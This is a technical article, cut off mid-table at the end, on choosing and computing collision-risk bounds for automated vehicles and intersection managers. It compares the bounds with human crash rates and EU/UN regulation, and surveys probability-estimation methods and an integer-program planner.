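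The other text, a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it takes effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and on monitoring vehicles in use than on pass/fail tests.

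Using a competent driver as the comparison still lowers the reference rate. An average crash rate includes drunk drivers and drivers who ignore the rules, and Shetty and colleagues attribute about half of all crashes to obvious errors of this kind. Excluding them would cut the reference from one crash per million entering vehicles to about one per two million. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they define a competent and careful driver, and does not recommend one method over another.

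### Adjusting for severity and exposure

The planner's Δ usually covers any contact between vehicles, while the human rates cover only reported crashes. Minor scrapes often go unreported, so the human rates understate how often vehicles touch. If Δ covers only injury crashes, the human rate used for comparison must also count only those. The Albuquerque intersection had 55 injury crashes and 94 with only property damage, so its injury rate is 0.94 per million vehicles, not 2.56. A 96% reduction, like the one for Waymo's taxis, would lower that to 0.04 per million, or one injury crash per 26 million vehicles.

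Exposure is the number of occasions on which a crash could happen. It matters here because the European figure is per hour and Δ is not. Take a car that crosses 60 intersections an hour, and suppose that one intersection collision in 300 kills someone (both figures are assumptions). If a quarter of deaths happen at intersections, as in the United States, the calculation runs as follows:

- 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour × ¼ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ intersection deaths per hour
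- 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 60 = 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per crossing
- 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 300 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per crossing, or one in 8 million

Most collisions involve two of the entering vehicles, so a single car's chance of being in a crash is roughly twice the intersection's rate of one crash per million entering vehicles. The human rate for comparison is therefore about two in a million. On these assumptions, the European figure is about 16 times stricter than the human rate, or about 5 times stricter if the car crosses only 20 intersections an hour.

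Crossings differ in risk, and the Joint Research Centre warns that simply adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions. One method it accepts is to weight each scenario by how often it occurs. A designer could set Δ the same way, accepting a higher risk in a rare, difficult turn if the risk in common turns is low enough to make up for it.

### Converting to the planner's scope

Suppose an intersection manager replans every second, and each plan has a bound Δ that covers all vehicles over its horizon. In the worst case, every plan uses its whole allowance in the one second before the next plan replaces it. The manager then permits 60 × Δ collisions a minute. Dividing by throughput gives the highest collision rate per vehicle:

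**collisions per vehicle ≤ (plans per minute × Δ) / (vehicles per minute)**

With Δ = 0.01% and 110 vehicles a minute, the collision rate is 60 × 0.0001 / 110 = 0.000055 per vehicle, or about one collision per 18,000 vehicles. With Δ = 1% and 156 vehicles a minute, it is 60 × 0.01 / 156 = 0.0038, or one per 260.

| | Δ = 0.01% | Δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput (vehicles per minute) | 110 | 156 |
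| Permitted collisions | one every 2 hours 47 minutes | one every 100 seconds |
| Vehicles per collision | 18,000 | 260 |
| Multiple of the human rate | 55 | 3,800 |

Loosening the bound a hundredfold gains 42% in throughput and raises the permitted collision rate per vehicle 70-fold.

These figures are upper limits, not measured collision rates. A planner that spreads its risk evenly over a five-second horizon would reach only a fifth of these limits, or one collision per 92,000 vehicles under the stricter bound and one per 1,300 under the looser one. Both rates still exceed the human rate. Replanning more often raises the limits, and Khonji and colleagues report that their planner can run more than once a second.

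The same formula works in reverse. To guarantee at most one collision per million vehicles at 110 vehicles a minute, the manager needs a Δ of 110 / 60 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.00018%. For the earlier example of four vehicles that cross together in 20 time steps, the same target permits four collisions per million such crossings. The required bound then depends on its scope:

| What Δ covers | Δ for one collision per million vehicles |
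|---|---|
| All vehicles over the whole crossing | 1 in 250,000 |
| All vehicles over one of four plans | 1 in 1 million |
| One of six pairs, one action each | 1 in 1.5 million |
| One pair at one of 20 time steps | 1 in 30 million |

When car A plans alone, it can set its bound at the human rate for one car's chance of being in a crash, about two in a million per crossing. In the running example, tightening the bound from 1% to this rate lengthens the shortest acceptable gap from 4.9 to 6.7 seconds. Better sensing that halves the uncertainty in B's arrival time, to a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, would offset this increase by reducing the gap to 4.8 seconds.

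That calculation relies on the normal distribution being accurate almost five standard deviations from the mean, where there is hardly any data. If there is one chance in 10,000 that the forecast is completely wrong, for instance because the sensors missed B, a Δ of one in a million is a poor measure of the real risk.

### Defending a looser bound

Bounds in research on intersection planners mostly lie between 0.01% and 15%, though Huang and colleagues used a risk budget of one in a million in one of their tests. Ren and colleagues' 5% bound for a whole turn is about 3,600 times Shetty and colleagues' limit for a left turn. Although loose bounds need a better justification on a road, they make sense in an experiment because a few hundred trials can show the effects of a 5% risk but not those of a one-in-a-million risk.

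One defence of a 5% bound is that planners overestimate risk, so the true risk is much lower. Ren and colleagues' trajectories had no collisions in 10,000 samples, which suggests a true risk below about 0.03% if their forecast is right. That is a safety factor of at least 150, though it falls well short of proving a factor of 3,600. Not every planner has this margin. Huang and colleagues' planner collided as often as its 1% bound allowed. The margin also comes largely from crude approximations, so improving the risk calculation without tightening Δ will produce a faster planner that crashes more often.

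The more serious defence is that a computed collision may not happen, because B's driver can brake and so can A's emergency system. Human drivers rely on such braking all the time. The average driver accepts a 5-second gap, which carries a computed risk of 0.6% in the running example, but drivers don't crash in one out of every 170 left turns.

Traffic engineers use the term "conflict" for an event that would end in a crash unless someone brakes or swerves. For left turns across oncoming traffic, Shetty and colleagues use earlier research's figure of 1,490 conflicts per collision. If every collision the planner computes is really a conflict, the ceiling under the 1% bound drops from one collision per 260 vehicles to one per 390,000, the same as the crash rate at the Albuquerque intersection. Under the 0.01% bound, it drops to one per 27 million, far below the human rate.

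So the defence could work, but a designer has to check whether the forecast already includes B's braking. If it does, the planner can't count that braking again. Shetty and colleagues note that their own calculation had already allowed for braking, so the remaining conflicts were the harder ones and the true ratio was probably well below 1,490.

There also has to be room to brake. In their example, A turns left from behind a queue and B first sees it from 12 metres away. If B is travelling at 40 km/h and its driver reacts in 0.7 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 23 metres to stop and hits A at about 34 km/h. If B is automated, it might brake as the EU regulation assumes for emergency braking, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration that builds up to 6 m/s² over another 0.3 seconds. It then needs about 13 metres to stop, so it still hits A, but at about 13 km/h, which makes the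 crash much less severe.

A designer can multiply the planner's risk by the failure rate of the emergency brake only if the two fail independently. An emergency brake that uses the same cameras as the planner will often miss the same car, so their failures are not independent. The Joint Research Centre sets a similar condition for manufacturers who want to split a safety target among parts of a system.

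Braking also uses up the time that the looser bound was meant to save. The 1% bound allows up to one computed collision every 100 seconds. If braking turned each of these into an emergency stop, there would be up to 36 stops an hour, each in the middle of an intersection with vehicles close behind, and throughput would probably fall below 156 vehicles a minute.

Some risks are missing from the calculation. Khonji and colleagues' system can also handle human drivers, but it assumes that they obey traffic lights. For one approach to an intersection in Maryland, Shetty and colleagues estimated that the chance of someone running the light as it turned red was 11% per light change just after 4 a.m. and 32% around noon. Most of these violations probably happen so soon after the change that cross traffic has barely started, but they are frequent enough to matter when Δ is 0.01%.

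A designer can therefore use a bound looser than the human crash rate if measurements support the margin. If tests show that braking prevents 99 of every 100 computed collisions, including those caused by sensor faults, Δ can be 100 times the target rate. Without such tests, the designer should assume that every computed collision happens.

Shetty and colleagues argue that even a human-level target would be impractical for a car that can't see past the queue. With the ratio of 1,490, their limit of one crash per 71,000 turns allows a 2.1% chance of a conflict, so the car may turn only if oncoming vehicles arrive less than about once every 48 seconds. To be 99.99% sure of that, it has to watch an empty lane for 443 seconds. Most of this wait comes from the confidence level they chose. At 95% confidence the wait would be 144 seconds, and a car that already knew the usual traffic flow might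 not need to wait at all. The Waymo results published since also count against their conclusion that cars without radio links can't be safe enough at intersections, although crash figures don't show how long the taxis waited.

### Who should set the number

For a single automated car, the European and UN rules let the manufacturer choose the bound, subject to review by an approval authority. The manufacturer has a reason to choose a loose bound, because passengers notice when a car hesitates, while people outside the car bear part of the extra risk. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and no federal regulation for automated driving exists yet, as Sidley explains, so no approval authority reviews the choice. The Joint Research Centre suggests that manufacturers consider the public's low tolerance for crashes by driverless vehicles and tighten their criteria over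 time.

An intersection manager controls vehicles from many manufacturers, so no single manufacturer can sensibly choose the manager's Δ. The vehicle rules cover the manager only indirectly. The EU regulation, for example, requires manufacturers to describe any roadside equipment that the vehicle needs and to test what happens when remote functions fail. The road authority is better placed to choose Δ because it already tracks crashes at its intersections and is accountable for both crashes and delays.

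The public decision should be about a crash rate, such as one injury crash per 20 million entering vehicles. People can debate that figure and compare it with rates on other roads. Engineers can then derive the risk bound Δ and publish the conversion, including the scope of Δ, the replanning rate and any credit for emergency braking. A regulator would achieve little by fixing Δ directly, because two planners with the same Δ of 0.01% can have very different crash rates.

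### Occupants and people outside

The bound could also depend on who would be hurt. The EU regulation prohibits ranking the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of people inside, and it bans weighting people by personal characteristics. These provisions deal with emergencies in which some risk to life is unavoidable, but a planner that routinely accepts more risk for pedestrians than for its passengers would be hard to reconcile with them.

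A stricter bound for pedestrians and cyclists is easier to justify. Under the regulation, collision avoidance should take vulnerability into account, and in San Francisco, according to Shetty and colleagues, 58% of fatal crashes near intersections involve pedestrians. The same bound on collisions protects vulnerable people less, because a collision is more likely to kill them. If a collision at a given speed is ten times as likely to kill a pedestrian as a car passenger (an invented figure), equal protection from death requires a Δ one tenth as large for pedestrians. Passengers have also chosen the ride and benefit from a quicker trip, while pedestrians get nothing in return for the risk.

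Vehicles can end up with unequal risks even when nobody intends it. A manager with a single Δ for the whole intersection allocates risk wherever doing so increases throughput most. If that is always the left turn from a side road, the residents who make that turn bear most of the risk every day, even though the total stays within the bound. Also limiting each vehicle's risk would prevent this but would reduce throughput somewhat.

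## Computing the probability of a collision

The planner has to compute a collision probability for every manoeuvre it considers and compare it with Δ. The exact value is rarely available. Even if both cars' positions are normally distributed and a collision means only that their centres come within a certain distance, the probability is an integral with no closed-form solution. Planners therefore use either an upper bound, which can't be below the true probability if its assumptions hold, or an estimate, which can be too high or too low. Overestimating the probability holds up traffic, while underestimating it lets the planner accept more risk than Δ allows.

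### The half-plane bound

Bai and colleagues start from the expected positions of cars A and B at one time step and the covariance of each position. If the two position errors are independent and normally distributed, the position of A relative to B is also normally distributed, and its covariance is the sum of the two cars' covariances. A collision means the cars' centres are within a distance d of each other, so the relative positions that count as collisions fill a circle of radius d.

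The simplification is to replace this circle with everything on one side of a straight line. Measured along the line through the two expected positions, any separation below d counts as a collision, however far apart the cars are sideways. This region, a half-plane, contains the whole circle, so its probability is at least as high. It is also easy to calculate, because only errors in one direction matter. Let σ be the standard deviation of the relative position in that direction, D the distance between the expected positions, and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Then

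**Pr(collision) ≤ Φ((d − D) / σ)**

The right-hand side is at most Δ when

**D ≥ d + z(1 − Δ) × σ**

where z(1 − Δ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability Δ. The last term is the safety margin. The table gives it for σ = 0.5 m, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.35 m in each car's own position.

| Risk bound (one pair, one time step) | z | Safety margin | Time to cover it at 50 km/h |
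|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 m | 0.05 s |
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.16 m | 0.08 s |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 1.86 m | 0.13 s |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 2.38 m | 0.17 s |

The margin is proportional to σ, so a strict bound adds little to it when position estimates are accurate. Tightening the bound from 1% to one in a million adds 1.22 m to the margin here, or 0.09 seconds at 50 km/h. For A's left turn in front of a human driver, the same change lengthens the shortest acceptable gap by 1.9 seconds.

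The half-plane itself adds little error. For two cars 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, the smallest circles that contain each car at any heading touch when their centres are d = 4.85 m apart. When the bound gives 1%, the true probability that the circles overlap is about 0.9%, assuming equal errors in all directions.

The circles cause a bigger error. If the front of A meets the side of B at a right angle, the cars touch when their centres are 3.15 m apart. The circles therefore add 1.7 m of empty space, more than the 1.16 m margin for uncertainty at 1%. Khonji and colleagues represent each car as three overlapping circles when planning its path, which reduces the empty space to about 0.7 m in the same example.

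The two cars' position errors may also not be independent. If both cars use the same satellite corrections, both position estimates may be too far north, and this shared error doesn't change the estimated distance between the cars. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, σ falls from 0.5 m to 0.35 m and the margin needed at 1% falls from 1.16 m to 0.82 m, so a bound that assumes independence is too high. It would be too low if the errors tended to point in opposite directions, which is less likely for positioning errors.

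The calculation takes one short formula per pair of cars and time step, and optimisation software can handle the resulting constraint efficiently, so the method is popular in planners that adjust speed and steering continuously. Bai and colleagues take the direction of the line from the previous plan. This is safe because a half-plane at distance d in any direction contains the circle, though a poor direction loosens the bound.

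Xu and colleagues use almost the same formula, but only at the moment when B's forecast path comes closest to A's present position. They describe the result as an upper bound on the true risk, which is correct for that moment if A stays where it is. If A moves, it could meet B somewhere else, and the formula does not cover that. Their whole cycle of tracking, forecasting and planning takes 12.7 milliseconds.

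### A separate region for each car

Vitale, Kolios and Ellinas (2022), in *Periodic and Event-Triggering for Joint Capacity Maximization and Safe Intersection Crossing*, give each car its own ellipse, which contains the car's centre with probability 1 − ε. The intersection manager keeps the ellipses, enlarged for the size of the cars, from occupying the same conflict area at the same time. A collision then requires at least one car to be outside its ellipse, so

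**Pr(collision) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)² ≤ 2ε**

For a normal distribution, the half-length of the ellipse along each of its axes is

**semi-axis = √(−2 ln ε × λ)**

where λ is the variance of the position along that axis. In their model, the variance does not depend on the accelerations that the manager chooses, so the manager can compute the size of every ellipse in advance.

This convenience requires more space between the cars. If two cars have equal uncertainty and a combined σ of 0.5 m, each has a variance of 0.125 m². A pair risk of 1% means ε = 0.5%, which gives each ellipse a semi-axis of 1.15 m. The two ellipses together need 2.3 m between the cars, about twice the 1.16 m that the half-plane bound needs. At a pair risk of one in a million, the ellipses need 3.8 m and the half-plane bound needs 2.38 m.

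Two causes contribute about equally to the difference. Adding the semi-axes allows for both cars reaching their error limits in the worst direction at once, whereas independent errors partly cancel. Each ellipse also guards against errors in every direction, including those that move a car away from the other. The half-plane formula gives a probability of about two in a million for a separation of 2.3 m beyond d, so the stated 1% is about 5,000 times too high.

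Still, unlike the half-plane bound, the 2ε bound holds even if the two errors are correlated. It also holds for any distribution, as long as each region contains its car with probability 1 − ε. But each ellipse applies to a single time step, so over a crossing of 20 steps the bound on the collision probability rises to 40ε.

### Counting collisions in random samples

Monte Carlo sampling estimates the probability of a collision by counting instead of using a formula. The computer repeatedly draws random positions for both cars and checks whether the cars overlap. The estimate is the share of draws in which they do. The method needs no circle or half-plane, and it works for any distribution that a computer can draw from.

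Khonji and colleagues sample from learned path distributions. Each distribution, called a probabilistic flow tube, consists of an average path and a covariance at every time step. They built the tubes in CARLA, a driving simulator, by driving each manoeuvre many times with slightly different controller settings to imitate cars from different makers. They left out runs that strayed more than a metre from the path, which removes some of the errors most likely to cause a collision. For a pair of manoeuvres, they estimate the probability of overlap at six time steps per second and combine these probabilities with the product formula.

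That formula treats the steps as independent, but a car with a sluggish controller is late at every step of its turn. For the earlier left turn, which has a true risk of 0.6%, the formula would give about 3.5% at six steps a second, and a planner with a 1% bound would wrongly reject the turn.

Very brief collisions can instead make the estimate too low. *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) points out that neither the sum nor the product formula is a guaranteed upper or lower bound on the collision probability, because both miss collisions between time steps. In a sixth of a second, a car at 50 km/h moves 2.3 m, which is far enough for two cars to clip corners and separate.

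Some methods correct for the repeated counting. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) adds up only the probability of entering a collision during each interval, so it counts a long overlap only once, when it begins. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) similarly counts only the area that the vehicle newly sweeps at each step. A simpler correction, when sampling, is to draw one controller setting per car, simulate both complete paths, and count at most one collision per pair of paths. This is similar to de Groot and colleagues' use of full trajectories.

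Estimating a small probability accurately takes many samples. With N samples and a true probability p, the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np). Measuring a risk of 0.01% to within about 10% therefore takes a million samples. Showing only that the risk is below 0.01% takes fewer. If none of 30,000 independent samples ends in a collision, the risk is below 0.01% with 95% confidence. For a risk of one in a million, measuring it to the same precision takes 100 million samples, and showing that the risk is below that level takes 3 million.

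Importance sampling reduces this work by drawing dangerous errors more often than they really occur and giving each a correspondingly smaller weight. In one example from *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (Schmerling and Pavone, 2016), estimating a collision probability of 0.4% for an aeroplane on a 13-second path took under 2 seconds. That is fast enough for a final check of one path, but too slow for comparing many candidates several times a second, even on today's faster computers.

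Khonji and colleagues avoid the delay by doing most of the sampling before any car arrives. Their cars choose from a fixed set of manoeuvres, so the computer can store the risk for every combination of positions along them. At six steps a second, a five-second manoeuvre has 30 positions, and two manoeuvres that meet at a conflict point have 30² = 900 combinations. The 24 conflict points of a simple four-way intersection therefore need 21,600 entries for each combination of vehicle sizes. Covering three manoeuvres jointly at the same point would take 27,000 entries, and covering four would take 810,000.

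During operation, the planner just looks up the collision probability in a table, but the table is valid only for the conditions that produced the path distributions. Cars follow their paths less closely on a wet road, so a manager needs a separate table for rain or has to use the rain table all year.

Sampling can also make a vague forecast look safe. Suppose that B's expected position is exactly where A will be, and that a collision means the centres are within 3 m. If B's position has a standard deviation of 1 m in each direction, the probability of a collision at that moment is 99%. The probability falls to 4.4% with a standard deviation of 10 m and to 0.5% with 30 m, which satisfies a 1% bound. These figures are correct if B really could be that far away. But if the forecasting software overstates the standard deviation, the bound can allow A to drive straight at B.

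*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* calls this problem probability dilution. The half-plane bound avoids it, since the bound is always above 50% when the expected positions coincide, and its safety margin always grows with σ. The half-plane bound is cruder, but it is safer here because it ignores how thinly the probability is spread.

### Forecasts with several outcomes

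B may yield, turn left or drive straight on, and a single ellipse that covers all three can be centred on a place where B will almost certainly not be. The usual alternative is a mixture, with one normal distribution per outcome. The probability of a collision is then the weighted sum

**Pr(collision) = π₁P₁ + π₂P₂ + …**

where πₖ is the probability of outcome k and Pₖ is the probability of a collision if it happens. Ren and colleagues calculate a separate margin for each outcome, using the same normal formula as the half-plane bound. Each outcome has its own risk limit, and the weighted sum of those limits equals the share of Δ for that vehicle and time step. A planner could therefore accept more risk in an unlikely outcome, though in their comparison of methods they give every outcome the same limit.

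Combining the outcomes into one normal distribution can understate the risk of a collision. Suppose A must stay ahead of B, and B ends up about 1 m along the road with a probability of 98% or about 10 m along with a probability of 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 m in each case. One normal distribution with the same overall mean and variance puts the limit for a 1% risk at 4.9 m. The true risk there is 2%, because the rare outcome lies almost entirely beyond that point. With a 0.01% bound, the limit moves to 7.2 m but the risk is still 2%, 200 times the bound.

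According to *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025), modern forecasting models label each sampled path with the intention behind it, so a planner can build the mixture by grouping the paths by label and estimating a mean and covariance for each group. With few samples, these estimates are themselves uncertain. Ren and colleagues describe a method that enlarges the estimated mean and spread to account for this uncertainty and provide a guarantee that holds with a chosen level of confidence.

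Xu and colleagues instead use only the most likely manoeuvre. They argue that a weighted sum can understate the danger of an unlikely manoeuvre that would probably end in a collision. But if the weights are right, the weighted sum is the probability of a collision, and ignoring the other manoeuvres can greatly understate it. Suppose B has a 60% chance of driving on, with no risk to A, and a 40% chance of turning left, with a 50% risk of a collision. The true risk is 20%, but the risk for the most likely manoeuvre is zero. As a safeguard, their method increases B's covariance when two manoeuvres are about equally likely. The size of the increase depends on how much the estimates of B's present state differ between manoeuvres, and early in the approach they may hardly differ.

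### Moment bounds

A planner that knows only the mean and standard deviation of a distribution can use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution that has them. The probability of being more than k standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²), which makes the safety margin

**margin = σ × √((1 − Δ) / Δ)**

With σ = 0.5 m, the margin is 1.5 m for Δ = 10%, 5 m for 1%, 50 m for 0.01% and 500 m for one in a million. A moment bound is therefore useless for any Δ near the human crash rate.

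A test problem from Ren and colleagues allows a comparison with other methods. B ends up about 1 m or about 10 m along the road with equal probability, again with a standard deviation of 1 m (they give no units). The task is to find the nearest limit that B exceeds with a probability of at most 5%. The formulas give these results:

| Method | Limit | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 11.3 m | 5% |
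| One margin per outcome, 5% each | 11.6 m | 2.5% |
| One normal distribution for both outcomes | 13.1 m | 0.05% |
| Largest of 2,000 samples | about 13.2 m | about 0.05% |
| Cantelli's inequality | 25.6 m | practically zero |

The scenario approach, which takes the largest sample, was by far the fastest method in Ren and colleagues' own comparison. It took 0.04 milliseconds, while computing one margin per outcome took 260 milliseconds. The single normal distribution is cautious in this case only because the two outcomes are equally likely.

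### Reachable regions

Liu, Adu and colleagues (2023), in *RADIUS*, bound the risk for any distribution with a smooth density. Before the drive, their software computes a polygon for each short time interval of each manoeuvre. The polygon contains everywhere that the car could be during the interval, including its steering and braking errors. During the drive, the calculation has four steps:

1. Enlarge the polygon by the size of the other vehicle, so that a collision means the other vehicle's centre is inside it.
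2. Cover the polygon with small right-angled triangles.
3. On each triangle, replace the probability density with a quadratic function that is never below it.
4. Integrate these functions exactly and add up the results over all triangles, time intervals and vehicles.

Every step overestimates the risk. The polygons cover whole time intervals, so the method can't miss a collision that happens between two time steps, but adding up the intervals' probabilities can count a collision that spans several intervals more than once.

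Liu and colleagues compared RADIUS with Cantelli's inequality in 9,000 random cases, using estimates from a million samples per case as the reference. RADIUS overestimated the probability of a collision by 0.7 percentage points on average and 5.2 at most. Cantelli's inequality overestimated it by an average of 18 points for normal distributions and 47 for distributions with several peaks. RADIUS took 0.44 milliseconds per estimate on a computer with two powerful graphics cards, and Cantelli's inequality took 0.02. These averages don't show how large the error is when the risk is tiny. An error of 0.7 points would be harmless with a bound of 5%, but it would be 70 times as large as a bound of 0.01%.

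On a simulated three-lane highway with a 5% risk bound, the planner using RADIUS finished 80% of its runs and crashed in 0.8%, while the one using Cantelli's inequality finished 26% and crashed in 74%. Cantelli's inequality is overcautious, so the second planner often found no permissible plan. It crashed because it then kept its speed instead of stopping.

Liu and colleagues also simulated 1,000 left turns across oncoming traffic at each of five bounds:

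| Risk bound | Crashes | Average time to complete the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 8.9 s |
| 5% | 0.1% | 8.8 s |
| 10% | 0.5% | 8.2 s |
| 20% | 1.3% | 6.1 s |
| 50% | 4.4% | 5.9 s |

The planner still leaves much of the allowed risk unused. Wherever crashes occurred, the crash rate was 11 to 50 times lower than the bound, even though the other vehicles' positions came from the same distributions that the planner used.

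They also replaced the closed formula with 100 random samples per estimate. Planning time rose from 0.4 seconds to between 3.3 and 4.8, above the 3 seconds available. They attribute this to the sampling, but planning took 4.9 seconds when they kept the formula and stopped supplying its derivative, which tells the optimiser how the risk changes with the plan. The lack of a derivative therefore seems to matter at least as much as the sampling.

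*Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) estimates collision risk by fitting smooth functions to the areas that obstacles are likely to occupy at each time. The estimate is not a bound on the risk, because a fitted function can be below the true density in places.

### Learning the margin from past errors

Conformal prediction sets a margin around each forecast without needing a probability distribution from the forecasting software. The designer collects recorded crossings, measures how far each forecast was from what happened, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. With n records, the margin for a risk α is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. If the next crossing resembles the recorded ones, its error exceeds that margin with probability at most α. This holds even if the forecasting model is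 crude, but a bad model leads to a large margin.

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) uses this method for the automated vehicle's own movements. It compares the trajectories a simple model predicts with those the vehicle follows, then tightens the planner's constraints by the resulting margin. Any plan that satisfies the tightened constraints in the simple model also meets the chance constraint for the real vehicle.

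A strict bound requires a lot of data. The position in the list can't exceed n, so a 1% risk requires at least 99 records, a 0.01% risk 9,999, and a risk of one in a million 999,999. Unlike Monte Carlo samples, these records must come from real crossings if the guarantee is to cover real traffic. Setting a separate margin for each time step requires even more data. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the union bound to prove that the risk along a path is at most the sum of the risks at its steps. Dividing a 1% risk equally over 20 steps then allows 0.05% per step, which requires at least 1,999 records. Using the largest error in each recorded crossing gives one margin for all steps, so the risk doesn't have to be divided among them.

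The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If one crossing in ten happens in rain, a margin can fail in 0.5% of dry crossings and 5.5% of wet ones and still meet a 1% bound. Separate margins for wet and dry roads would fix this case, but each needs its own records. The guarantee no longer applies if other drivers respond to the new planner by behaving differently from those in the recordings.

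### Choosing a method

A sensible approach is to plan with a fast bound on the collision probability and sample many paths offline to measure how far the bound is from the true value. The choice of fast method depends mainly on what the designer knows about the errors and how small Δ is.

| Method | What it needs | Direction of error | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-plane bound | Independent, normal position errors | Slightly too high, more so if circles stand in for cars | One formula per pair and step | Connected cars with accurate positions |
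| Separate ellipses | A region of known probability for each car | Far too high | Sizes computed in advance | Correlated errors, where road space is plentiful |
| Sampling each step, with the product formula | Path distributions | Usually too high, but can miss brief collisions | A table lookup after long preparation | An intersection manager with a fixed set of manoeuvres |
| Sampling whole paths | A simulation of complete paths | Either way, less with more samples | 30,000 samples or more for a 0.01% bound | Filling tables and checking other methods |
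| One margin per outcome | A probability and normal distribution for each outcome | Too high | One formula per outcome | Human drivers with a few clear options |
| Moment bound | Mean and standard deviation only | Far too high | About 0.02 ms | Bounds of around 10% |
| RADIUS | A smooth density and precomputed regions | Too high, by 0.7 points on average | About 0.4 ms on graphics cards | Irregular distributions and bounds of a few per cent |
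| Conformal prediction | Records from similar conditions | Safe on average, but can be too low in some conditions | At least 9,999 records for a 0.01% bound | Forecasts whose stated probabilities are unreliable |

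## Planning for many vehicles with a menu of manoeuvres

An intersection manager with a table of collision probabilities still has to decide which vehicles go and which wait. Khonji and colleagues simplify this decision by limiting each vehicle to a short menu of ready-made manoeuvres and having the planner track the vehicles at each conflict point separately. The result is an integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and constraints are weighted sums of variables, some of which must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such problems exactly, though not always quickly.

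### The menu

In the simplest version, a vehicle can carry out its manoeuvre, such as a left turn, or wait. A version with three actions lets it wait, turn slowly or turn fast.

Software computes the path for each manoeuvre beforehand, in two rounds. The first round finds a smooth path that avoids kerbs and stays within the vehicle's steering and acceleration limits. The second adjusts each path to keep it clear of paths it does not cross, allowing for vehicle size and typical steering errors. On maps of a square in Moscow and an intersection in Abu Dhabi, the second round removed the overlaps left by the first.

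The second round matters because the planner counts risk only at conflict points. Two vehicles whose paths never cross add nothing to the computed risk, however narrowly they pass each other. The optimiser discourages narrow passes but does not bound the probability that they end in a collision, so a designer should check that risk separately.

In their simulations, the manager replans every second. A vehicle that has started its manoeuvre continues it, and the manager treats that vehicle as a moving obstacle in later plans. If a vehicle strays far from its path, for example by making an illegal turn, the manager stops all traffic until that vehicle has cleared the intersection.

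### Keeping track of each conflict point

A joint action assigns one action to every vehicle. With 16 vehicles and two actions each, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 joint actions at every step, and with three actions each there are about 43 million.

A conflict point involves only the vehicles whose paths meet there. Two vehicles have just four joint actions if each has two actions, or nine if each has three. For 24 such points, the total is 96 or 216 joint actions. The state at each point is also small, because it contains only the time step and what each of those vehicles is doing.

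This works only if few vehicles share a point. Six vehicles with three actions each have 729 joint actions at a single point. Khonji and colleagues show that the number of variables and constraints grows only polynomially if the number of vehicles per point is bounded. A program of moderate size can still take a long time to solve.

### The integer program

The program has three kinds of variable. Each one refers to a conflict point i, a time step k, a state s at that point and a joint action a:

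- x is the probability that the plan reaches s at step k and takes action a there.
- y is the same probability, excluding cases in which a collision has already happened.
- z is 1 if the plan chooses a in s, and 0 if it doesn't.

Khonji and colleagues write both x and y as x, with different superscripts. The objective is total expected progress:

**maximise Σ x(i, k, s, a) × U(s, a)**

U is the progress of the vehicles at that point. A vehicle that passes several conflict points counts at only one of them.

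The flow constraints work like those for water in a network of pipes. All the probability that flows into a state has to flow out again through the actions taken there:

**Σₐ x(i, 0, s₀, a) = 1**

**Σₐ x(i, k, s′, a) = Σ x(i, k−1, s, a) × T(s, a, s′)**

The sum on the right of the second equation runs over all states and actions at the previous step, and T is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The same equations hold for y, except that each term on the right is also multiplied by 1 − r(s), the probability of no collision in s, so y shrinks whenever a collision is possible.

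The risk constraint adds up the probabilities of a first collision in each state that the plan might reach:

**Σ r(s₀) + Σ y(i, k, s, a) × (1 − r(s)) × T(s, a, s′) × r(s′) ≤ Δ**

The first sum covers the risk at each conflict point at the start, and the second covers everything that follows. Together they give the plan's execution risk. The constraint is linear because r and T are known in advance, leaving y as the only unknown.

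The remaining constraints restrict which actions a plan can include. It can include at most one joint action in each state, and x and y must be zero for any action it does not include. A vehicle that passes several conflict points must also take the same action at all of them. Otherwise, car A could go at one point while waiting at another.

In the published formulas, the constraint that links the variables to z covers y but not x, and anyone building the planner from them should correct this. As written, the program could calculate progress as if every vehicle went and risk as if every vehicle waited. The omission is probably a misprint, because Alyassi and Khonji link both variables to z in their earlier program for a single vehicle.

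Adding risks across conflict points assumes that any two vehicles can collide at no more than one point. The sum is an upper bound, but the error is tiny for small risks. For example, two independent risks of 0.5% add up to 1%, while the true total is 0.9975%.

The program may overestimate risk more when it plans several steps ahead. Khonji and colleagues calculate r for a pair of vehicles over a whole manoeuvre, which takes longer than one planning step, so a plan with several steps seems to count part of the same risk more than once.

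### Two cars by hand

Suppose A wants to turn left and B is coming the other way, but now both are connected automated vehicles and a manager directs them. A's turn is worth 6 points of progress and B's crossing is worth 10. If both go now, the probability of a collision is 0.6%.

| Joint action | Progress | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| A goes, B waits | 6 | 0 |
| B goes, A waits | 10 | 0 |
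| Both go | 16 | 0.6% |

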